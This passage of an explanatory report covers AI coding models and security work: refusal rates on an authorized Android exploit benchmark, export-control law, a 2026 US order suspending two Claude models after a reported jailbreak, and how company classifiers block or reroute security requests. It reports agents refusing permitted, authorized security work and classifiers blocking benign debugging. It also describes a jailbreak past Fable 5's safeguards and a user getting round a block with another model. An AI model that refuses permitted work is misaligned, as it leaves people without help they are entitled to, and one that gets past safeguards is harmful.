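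Models can still refuse users who have verified access for security work. *MobileCyBench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents look for flaws in test copies of 13 Android apps and submit one exploit per run. Although the researchers had this access, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, refused in 25.0% of runs with the model Opus 4.8 and 42.4% with Opus 5. The researchers found no refusals in the available transcripts from two OpenAI models and the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

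A bounty hunter might see fewer refusals, because the agents had to write either a malicious app for a victim's phone or a script that misused an ordinary account, both of which look more like attacks than bug reports. In 11 of the 66 runs with a refusal, the exploit still worked because the agent had already saved it or continued after refusing. But the agents were attacking isolated copies with no real users, which is about the safest setting for proving a flaw.

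An assistant limited to causing a harmless crash could not have proved these flaws. The researchers' general checks, for crashes and for leaked or altered test data, never caught a successful exploit; only checks written for the particular app did. One agent found that the Android app for Home Assistant, which controls devices in people's homes, accepted location updates from any other app on the phone. A malicious app could falsely report that the owner had arrived home, and the system could then unlock the front door. Proving this flaw requires sending a false location, which is also how an attacker would exploit it.

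A user whose assistant refuses to build a proof can still report the flaw. Guidance from CISA and its partners lists a summary of the vulnerability as one example of the minimum a program might require. The maintainers would then have to build the proof themselves, and they already have more reports than they can handle. Instead of refusing, an assistant could test the exploit only on a copy of the software on the user's own machine. That would suit most programs that cover downloadable software, but not those for online services, which outsiders usually can't copy.

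## What export controls restrict, from Wassenaar to the 2026 order on Claude models

Export controls cover what someone sends to another country or shares with a foreign citizen at home, whereas bug bounties and anti-hacking laws mostly concern what someone does to a particular system. Some items require a government license before they can be exported. Security researchers often export in this sense, for instance by emailing an exploit to a software maker abroad. In 2013 a group of governments agreed to control some hacking tools this way. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went further and restricted who could use two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

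### What the Wassenaar list controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that maintains common lists of weapons and dual-use goods for its members to control. It had 41 members in 2013. Members are expected to update their national lists when the common lists change, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and each interprets the wording for itself.

The entries that the group added in 2013 depend on the term "intrusion software". The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Dual-Use List* (2015) defines it by two conditions. First, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protections such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted part of a device. Second, it must extract or change data, or alter how a program normally runs so that the program executes instructions from outside.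 The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which researchers use daily, as well as copy-protection software and software for tracking lost devices.

Many working exploits meet both conditions. An input that only crashes a program does not, because it takes no data and runs no outside instructions. React2Shell is harder to classify, because the simplest exploit may not have had to defeat any protection. The firewall bypasses that Vercel paid for fit the definition better.

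The entries control systems, equipment and software specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. They also control the technical information, called "technology" in export law, for developing it. Under these entries, a spyware company needs a license to sell the platform that puts an exploit on victims' phones and collects their data, but not to sell the exploit alone.

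The goal was to regulate commercial spyware such as FinFisher without restricting information about vulnerabilities, according to Just Security, which doubted that the wording achieved this. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* says that the group, which campaigns against surveillance, had cautiously welcomed the 2013 decision. It adds that a control list must describe each item clearly and objectively, which is difficult when surveillance tools use the same techniques as ordinary products.

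### The US draft of 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed its version of the Wassenaar controls on May 20, 2015, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The proposal would have required a license to export covered items to every destination except Canada, according to Arent Fox's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*. BIS acknowledged that the draft covered penetration testing products.

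Google (2015) told BIS that it would have to request "thousands - maybe even tens of thousands" of licenses. The company has staff in many countries, so an email, a bug tracker entry or even a conversation about a flaw could have counted as an export. BIS had already stated, in published answers to common questions, that it would not control information about a vulnerability and its causes. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, objected that these answers made the draft neither narrower nor clearer.

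Much of the trouble came from the entry on technology for developing intrusion software. Showing a software maker why a flaw is dangerous often requires explaining how to exploit it. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* notes that this entry would have covered proofs of concept and programs that automatically generate vulnerabilities. Symantec, FireEye and other security companies also complained that the definition of intrusion software covered defensive products, because some of them hook into a system and modify its code.

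The US draft made the problem worse because, on a plain reading, it seemed to cover exploits. The UK had adopted the same entries without trying to control exploits or vulnerability reports, according to the digital rights group EFF (2015), so rewriting the US draft might have been enough. But many of the almost 300 comments BIS received also criticized the entries themselves. In 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to industry representatives that the US would not implement the entries and would seek changes to them, according to Learn Export Compliance. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who took part in the talks, wrote in The Hill that every other member had already put them into national law.

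### What the amendment exempted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three negotiated changes that were in place by December 2017. The entries on equipment and software now cover "command and control" of intrusion software instead of operating it or communicating with it. BIS considered this a more precise description of tools that people can use maliciously. A new note exempts software limited to providing updates authorized by the system's owner or administrator.

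The third change matters most to people who find flaws. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from its controls on technology for intrusion software and for the platforms that deliver it. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a vulnerability, reporting it to those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with those responsible for dealing with it. A further note preserves national authorities' right to check that exporters comply.

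Like coordinated disclosure, this exemption depends on who receives the information and why. A researcher can send a detailed explanation of an exploit to a foreign software maker without a license, but may need one to send the same explanation to a foreign broker who plans to sell it. The exemption does not limit how much the researcher may prove.

CyberScoop reported that security researchers and officials broadly welcomed the changes. Moussouris said that people doing disclosure and incident response would no longer have to worry about needing a license to share their tools abroad. Her description is slightly broader than the text, which exempts the technology entries but not the attack platforms themselves.

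### How License Exception ACE works

The US adopted the amended entries in October 2021. The rule requires a license to export attack platforms and the technology behind them, but License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) waives this requirement for most exports, with no application needed if the exporter meets its conditions.

The current text, in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, withholds the exception from countries that the US embargoes or lists as sponsors of terrorism. It also excludes government users in a longer list of countries, with narrow allowances for police investigations and national incident response teams in a few of them, such as Israel and Taiwan. Private users in countries including China and Russia can receive items for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. For other purposes, the exception generally covers only banks and other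 financial firms, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies in those countries.

Whatever the destination, exporters also can't use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against an information system without authorization from its owner, operator or administrator. The exception therefore depends largely on authorization, which suits products such as Cobalt Strike that penetration testers buy to imitate attackers. Crowell & Moring's *Close of Comments on Commerce Cyber Rule* describes how criminals use Cobalt Strike to stay inside a network, move between machines and encrypt the victim's data.

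The table shows how the intrusion software entries apply to each kind of item. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* confirms that the US rule does not control intrusion software itself.

| What someone sends abroad | Treatment under the entries |
|---|---|
| A flaw report to the software's maker | No license needed |
| A proof of concept that accompanies the report | No license needed for the code or the explanation |
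| A working exploit by itself | No license needed |
| Private instructions for developing exploits, sent to someone with no part in fixing the flaw | License needed unless ACE applies |
| A platform for generating, delivering or commanding intrusion software | License needed unless ACE applies |
| Any of these after unrestricted publication | Generally outside the US export regulations |

BIS expected the new entries to require about 50 license applications a year from all exporters, while about 1,010 shipments a year would qualify for ACE. These estimates are rough because BIS derived them from general trade statistics, but 50 is far below the thousands of applications that Google alone had expected under the 2015 draft. The controls became tolerable for researchers largely because they were narrowed. They don't cover published tools, so they do little to stop an attacker who needs only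 Metasploit.

The list controls software for generating exploits, but not the exploits themselves. The entry covers only software "specially designed or modified" for that purpose, so it probably excludes a general-purpose assistant that can write exploits on request, though it might cover a model trained specifically to write them. The Commerce Department did not rely on this entry when it restricted Anthropic's models.

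### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block many security requests, including some that are probably harmless. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work.

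Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a letter to tell a single company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has regularly sent these letters to American exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China.

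Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including those living in the US on temporary visas and those who worked for Anthropic. It threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

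The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models or obtain them through diversion, according to a June 15 report by Freifeld of Reuters.

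On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic restored the model to some US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

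The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Lutnick announced that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic and several other companies also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

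### What weaker models could already do

Anthropic tried the tasks in Amazon's report on other models. Many less capable models could identify the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. For the one flaw with a demonstration, all eight models Anthropic lists could produce the same code as Fable 5. One of the eight was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already several generations old.

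On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws the company had seen as minor and previously known, and said that other public models found them without any bypass. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, described a much more serious bypass that gave access to unrestricted abilities such as finding zero-days and writing working exploits. Both accounts may be partly right, because a method can unlock more than its discoverers used it for, and Anthropic's comparison covers only the results in the report.

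The comparison also comes from Anthropic, which wanted its products back. It is still fairly strong evidence on the narrow point, because Anthropic named the models, reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and could expect rivals to notice a false claim about their products. It is much weaker evidence about Fable 5 as a whole. If the flaws were known and simple, many models would find them, and the test would not show how far ahead Fable 5 was on hard ones.

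### The government's reasons and the legal objections

The government had some grounds for concern. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and within three days of its release the government knew of a way around part of those safeguards. Anthropic had also said someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. No tester had found one for Fable 5, but an official could reasonably see a small bypass as a warning of a larger one.

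Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses of this kind. It argued that if one of them justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The letter had contained no specific details of the security concern.

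BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the order before a House committee in July. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government's technical assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. The center later tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

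Lawyers doubted that using an AI model counts as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument about foreigners inside the US. Giving them controlled technology can count as an export to their home country, but only if someone releases the technology to them. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The government could respond that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on enough of its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing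 because people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat sharing that program with a foreigner in the US as an export.

The military intelligence regulation also fit the order poorly, because it concerns particular countries, while the letter applied to citizens of every country, including close allies. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide requirement.

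The Harvard essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if someone needs them to develop a controlled item. The theory could have tied the order to the Wassenaar entries, since a private explanation of how to build an exploit may be technology for developing intrusion software. Such a control would have applied to certain answers and left the rest of the model available. But Lutnick's letter named the two models as a whole and mentioned no particular kind of output.

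On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for controls on emerging technology. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later. Kessler told the committee that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government before release.

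### Where the control fell

The order restricted who could receive the models, regardless of whether they were finding a flaw or exploiting it, or who owned the target. Under its terms, a Canadian engineer repairing her own company's software in Toronto lost access, but an American planning a break-in did not. License Exception ACE also depends on where recipients are, but it lets most of them receive even attack platforms unless the exporter has reason to expect unauthorized use. In practice, Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so everyone lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality.

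The trigger was Amazon's report, which concerned what the model did rather than who was using it. The model mostly found flaws, and once proved that a flaw was exploitable. The new classifier, introduced as the remedy, blocks that behavior whatever the user's nationality. A dispute over foreign access therefore ended with tighter limits on which stages of security work the model will help anyone with, including American maintainers who want to repair their own code.

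For the tasks in the report, the order reduced the help attackers could get from AI only slightly, if at all, because the other models stayed available throughout. One of them came from China, the first country that Lutnick named. The new classifier has the same weakness, because when it blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration.

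The order might have done more against a bypass that nobody had reported yet. If one had unlocked abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had, switching the models off would have denied attackers those abilities for 18 days and given Anthropic time to strengthen the safeguards. There is no public evidence that anyone had such a bypass. The benefit would have been smaller for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already limited it to chosen partners and the government restored access for a group of them after two weeks.

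Defenders lost access for the same 18 days. Scientific American warned that if a government can withdraw the best models overnight, companies outside the US may turn to weaker tools or Chinese ones. It cites the example of Mozilla, which used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox that it later fixed. The June order did not cover that model, so the example shows how useful such models can be to defenders, but not how much defenders lost while the order was in force.

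## What AI companies block for ordinary users

Most users of an AI assistant face rules that sort requests by the kind of work, rather than sorting people by nationality as the June order did, because the company often knows little about who is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish default rules like this and loosen them for people who go through an approval process.

The table applies what the two companies have published to four requests from a user without special approval. Fable 5.2 is the November 2026 successor to Fable 5.

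| Request | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI's standard safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in my code | Allowed if other models could find them too, but often blocked as a precaution | Allowed for source code | Allowed as part of code review |
| Prove this known flaw | Blocked if the proof is an exploit | May be blocked | Refused in OpenAI's example, with an offer of a version check |
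| Build a working exploit | Blocked | Blocked | Refused |
| Run it on a live system | Blocked | Blocked | Refused |

The refusals in the OpenAI column come from sample answers the company published for GPT-5.5 in May 2026, and its newer models may respond differently. Both companies now let anyone use their models to find and fix flaws, but not to write code that exploits them. The second row is the least certain because neither company gives ordinary users a clear rule for a proof of concept.

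### Anthropic's four categories

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories of request that it trains the model's classifiers to tell apart. The first, prohibited use, covers work that Anthropic believes helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or spyware, stealing data, knocking services offline, hiding from security software and sabotaging power or water systems. The classifiers are supposed to block all of it. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of these things, such as testing whether an attack can get past their monitoring, but blocks them anyway because they are so common in real attacks.

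This category could apply to people at quite an early step. Reproducing CVE-2025-55184, the React flaw that freezes a server, is a small denial-of-service attack, so a maintainer who wants to check a fix might seem to request something prohibited. The firewall bypasses that Vercel bought in December 2025 might also count as evading defenses.

The second category, high-risk dual use, covers the work of penetration testers and red teams: breaking in through a flaw or a stolen password, gaining further privileges, moving between machines, and developing and weaponizing exploits. It also covers security assessments of industrial, telephone and payment systems, and it explicitly includes bug bounty work. Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate from harmful work here: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The company expected to block these requests on Fable 5 until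 it could better limit access to people it could trust. The stage rule therefore stood in for an authorization rule that the company could not yet apply, which is why the classifiers can block bounty work that Anthropic's Usage Policy permits.

The third category, low-risk dual use, includes scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols, and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but says it still blocks "a large fraction" of them. The classifiers are not meant to block the last category, benign use, which includes debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs, responding to a break-in, and fixing flaws that are simple or already identified.

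Anthropic's detailed lists do not mention proofs of concept. They class asking about a historical vulnerability as benign and developing an exploit as high-risk, so a proof of concept falls somewhere in between. If it takes weeks to get from a crash to control, a classifier could reasonably allow a proof that only causes the crash. With React2Shell, the same request served as both demonstration and attack, so a classifier would probably treat any real proof as an exploit.

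### An uplift rule inside a stage rule

Most of the categories depend on the kind of work, but finding vulnerabilities appears in two of them. It is low-risk if other widely available models could find the flaw. If they could not easily do so, Anthropic calls it "high-uplift vulnerability finding" and places it in the high-risk category with exploit development. Only this comparison with other models decides whether the classifier should block a request to find a vulnerability.

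Anthropic reasons that a flaw many models can find will be found anyway, so defenders benefit if Fable finds it first, while a flaw only Fable can find would give an attacker something unavailable elsewhere. The drawback is that a maintainer who pays for the best model gets help only with flaws a weaker one would also have found, and not with the hardest flaws, which human reviewers are most likely to have missed.

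The rule is also hard to apply. Someone who asks Fable to check a file for flaws doesn't know which ones it contains, so a classifier can't judge them from the request. A classifier can also check the model's answer, but it would then have to estimate whether other companies' models would have found the same flaws. Anthropic says it aims to block the very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. Complexity is easier to judge than uplift, but it is only a rough guide, since a simple flaw can go unnoticed for years.

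The answer also changes over time, as an example from a draft scale for jailbreak severity shows. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would rate as serious on the scale, assuming nothing else could find it. A jailbreak that only got a model to find it today would score zero, because every scanner now detects it.

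Anthropic changed the rule with its next model. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that users could now have the model find software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them. The announcement makes no exception for flaws that other models would miss. Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model, from the line below Fable in Anthropic's range.

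The limit on compiled programs may work as a crude test of ownership. Developers usually have the source code of their own product, while an outsider looking for flaws in commercial software often has only the compiled version customers receive. But anyone can download the source code of an open-source project, and a company may have good reason to examine a compiled program it bought.

### The safety margin and the handover to a weaker model

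Making a classifier stricter lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic chose a strict setting, so a request has to look clearly safe to pass. The setting therefore blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behavior, so if the classifiers already block a wide range of harmless requests, a jailbreak may unlock only some of those. Anthropic says this happened with the technique Amazon reported in June, which unlocked only routine defensive work. Without a margin, an equally narrow jailbreak might have unlocked something dangerous. The drawback is that the classifiers block people whose harmless requests look a little like an attack.

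Anthropic reduces this problem by passing blocked security requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and gets the older model's answer. Anthropic says this switching is on by default and users can turn it off in the settings. When Fable 5 launched, the company said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. That figure also covered other subjects, including biology, and people who work in security can still be interrupted often even if the share among all users is low.

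For a request in the safety margin, the handover limits uplift fairly well, because the user still gets an answer but only one that was already available from a public model. The handover is less useful to someone who asks for an exploit. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists two categories that those models block by default: prohibited use and high-risk dual use, which includes exploiting vulnerabilities. A user whose exploit request goes from Fable to Opus will therefore probably be refused again. They can then reword the request or apply for looser limits.

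A block can also end a task. Anthropic tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, and counted every task that triggered the cybersecurity or biology safeguards as a failure. OSWorld does not test hacking, so ordinary computer work can evidently trigger the safeguards.

### What the newest models change

Anthropic has kept the limit on exploits while reducing how often its safeguards interrupt people. It said Claude Code users would see around 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of that drop came from the new permission to find flaws, which allowed some requests that used to be blocked, so the figure does not measure how much better the classifiers became at telling requests apart.

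Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% compared with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. Combined with the earlier drop, this suggests that Fable 5.2 would interrupt people about a sixth as often as Fable 5 did. That is only a rough guess, because the earlier figure is an average for Claude Code sessions and the newer one comes from early tests across three products. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation and hands security requests to Opus 4.8.

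In September, however, Anthropic made blocking slightly stricter for Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (2026) says its cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, but with a temporarily wider safety margin while the company works on false alarms. The card gives the model's ability as the reason. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users could get, on every cyber evaluation in the document. That probably also explains why Fable hands blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead of the much better Opus 5.5, since switching to Opus 5.5 would withhold very little capability.

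Cheaper models now have such limits too. Anthropic first tried its new cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7 before releasing its strongest models more widely, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* that by late September the company had extended the limits it once reserved for its best models to Sonnet 5.5, which beat Anthropic's flagship on one coding test. A rule that covered only the most expensive model would not have applied to Sonnet 5.5.

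Under Anthropic's current default, described in its help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, all users can have the generally available models review code, patch known issues, triage security alerts and find vulnerabilities "in your own source code." Malware analysis and exploit validation may trigger the company's classifiers. In July Anthropic had listed taking malware apart as benign for Fable 5, so either it has tightened the rule or the classifiers cannot reliably tell someone studying malware from someone writing it.

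Claude Enterprise customers can also use the stronger model, Mythos 5.2, through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and tracks whether anyone has fixed the flaws. They don't need individual approval for security work. The model has fewer safeguards, but customers get its results through a tool built to find and fix flaws. The product's design enforces a stage rule, with much less need for a classifier to identify the purpose of each request.

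### OpenAI's sample answers

OpenAI used React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) to show what its models would do at different levels of access. In the first of two examples, a user asks for a proof-of-concept exploit and a documentation file. With default access, GPT-5.5 either flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk or declines to write the exploit. If it declines, it offers a scanner that checks the installed version, rules for spotting attacks in logs, or documentation without exploit details. A user approved for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gets a deliberately vulnerable demonstration server, code that exploits it, and instructions.

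In the second example, the user asks the model to test that exploit on a live website by running a command that identifies the operating system. GPT-5.5 declines even for the approved user and suggests checking systems the user's organization owns, without using an exploit. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was released to a smaller group for work such as penetration testing, agrees. It writes a program for attacking live targets and reports breaking into the local demonstration server. The published answer includes no result from the live site.

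| Access to GPT-5.5 in May 2026 | Proof of concept for React2Shell | Test on a live site |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Refused, with defensive alternatives | No sample answer |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Written, with a demonstration server | Refused, with defensive alternatives |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No sample answer | Attack program written and tested locally |

Neither request includes the target's owner or the user's reason for wanting the code, so the answers differ only because of the account's level of access. OpenAI says it intended the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive about security work than GPT-5.5, not much more capable.

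An uplift rule would not have refused by default, since exploits for React2Shell had been public for five months. Refusing everyone was simpler, because OpenAI could apply the same default to every CVE without checking how much attack code was already circulating. A flaw patched the day before would also get the same protection as an old one.

The alternatives meet only some needs. A version check is usually enough for an administrator who wants to know whether the patch is in place, but it can't show whether a firewall would stop the attack on an unpatched server.

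### OpenAI's current defaults

OpenAI has since renamed the program Daybreak and created two levels, Blue and Red. For users without either level, OpenAI lists threat modeling, secure code review, patching and general defensive work as the main intended uses. The list does not include the requests that the standard safeguards block, so it is less specific than Anthropic's four categories.

The newest models are the most restricted. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several earlier models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organization has Red approval. Individuals normally can't apply for Red. A freelance researcher whom OpenAI has vetted for Blue therefore faces the same limits on GPT-6.2 Astra as a new user. Even in an approved organization, standard safeguards apply until someone switches Daybreak on.

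Anyone with Daybreak access must also agree to OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which bans using the company's services to help with "the compromise of the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system". The ban includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorization or beyond what the owner authorized. OpenAI's written policy therefore contains an authorization rule much like the one in Anthropic's Usage Policy, but in practice ordinary users face a stage rule.

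### Blocks on people fixing their own code

Users complain most about blocks on work that the companies say they want to support. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April to pick out interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Helton does red team work, so the question may well have had an offensive purpose, but it concerned only documented features. The error message said the request appeared to violate Anthropic's Usage Policy and suggested switching to an older model if the refusals continued. That wording was misleading because the system blocks some harmless requests on purpose.

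In June, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had handed over routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics during his first tests. Anthropic's list, published a few weeks later, classifies incident response and log analysis as benign use. By the company's standards, those handovers were mistakes or an effect of the safety margin.

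The harshest complaint is techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer's blog post published ten days after Fable 5.2 came out. The engineer had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a project. It found an oversight that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer was unwilling to hand over identity documents and wait several days for an exemption that might not come. Instead, the engineer used GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model running on EU servers, to prove that the flaw was real, help fix it and confirm that the fix worked.

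The post doesn't include the conversation or name the Claude model, so the exact trigger for the block can't be determined. If the classifier blocked the fix, it made a mistake, because Anthropic's published rules allow users to find flaws in their own source code and patch known ones. If it blocked an attempt to prove the flaw, it worked as intended. The engineer also wants to know whether public proof-of-concept code could work against the company's services, and reports that Claude refuses such requests and passes them to an older model that also resists. Better classifiers would not resolve that complaint, because it is about the rule itself.

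Such blocks also cost Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). This is some evidence that the blocks mattered in practice, though Perla's company benefits when customers use several models.

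Anthropic doesn't dispute that the safeguards block harmless work. At Fable 5's launch, in a statement quoted by CyberScoop, it called them "still stricter than would be ideal" and presented the strictness as a tradeoff for making the model's other abilities widely available. It also said it would refine the safeguards after release. The large drops in blocks since then suggest that it meant to do so, and that the original margin was wider than necessary, if the safeguards really are as robust as before. OpenAI addresses the problem within its product, where the default message invites people to rephrase their request or apply for access.

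These replies are reasonable for someone who does security work every week. They apply much less well to a small developer who rarely thinks about security, finds one flaw and wants to confirm the fix. That person is unlikely to apply for a special program in advance and may not return to the problem after a refusal.

### If finding and exploiting use the same reasoning

Another objection is that no rule can separate finding a flaw from exploiting it, because both require understanding how the code fails. Anthropic accepts the premise. According to its report on Claude Mythos Preview, cited in Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026), the same improvements that made the model better at finding and fixing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

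The default rules withhold exploits even when the model is able to write them. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers from learning about a flaw, but that an automatically generated exploit saves attackers the work of building one from a public report or a patch.

The claim that defenders gain more assumes they fix the flaws they learn about. Jeff Williams, who founded the web security organization OWASP and now helps run a security company, told Security Point Break that AI finds flaws on an industrial scale while most organizations still fix them at human speed. An attacker who gets a list of flaws from a public model has an advantage until organizations fix them.

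The work can also be split between assistants. In techtipsy's account, Claude found the flaw and GLM 5.3 proved it. A criminal could divide the work the same way, and the engineer notes that criminals can also use open-weight models altered to remove refusals. A stage rule at one company therefore protects only to the extent that models without such a rule are worse at the blocked step. In that sense the rule depends on uplift, even if its text never mentions it.

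### Leaving attack material out of the training

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on classifiers, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. The developer can instead try to make the model less capable of cyberattacks by leaving material about them out of its training data.

The objection about shared reasoning applies here too. If much of the skill of attacking comes from general programming ability, a filtered model would keep that part of the skill, and the part would grow as the developer improved the model's ordinary coding.

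Filtering training data has the advantage that no jailbreak can unlock knowledge a model never learned. Anthropic or OpenAI can restore blocked abilities for a hospital's security team after checking who they are, but they can't switch on knowledge the model doesn't have. Defenders and attackers alike can try to train the missing knowledge back in if they have the model's weights, some suitable material and enough computing power.

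## Deciding who may go further

Verified access lets an assistant go beyond its default stage rule for people whose identity and work the company has checked in advance, so the same request gets a different answer depending on who sends it. This covers most of what an authorization rule needs, but companies mostly take applicants' word about whose systems they will test.

### From Project Glasswing to open applications

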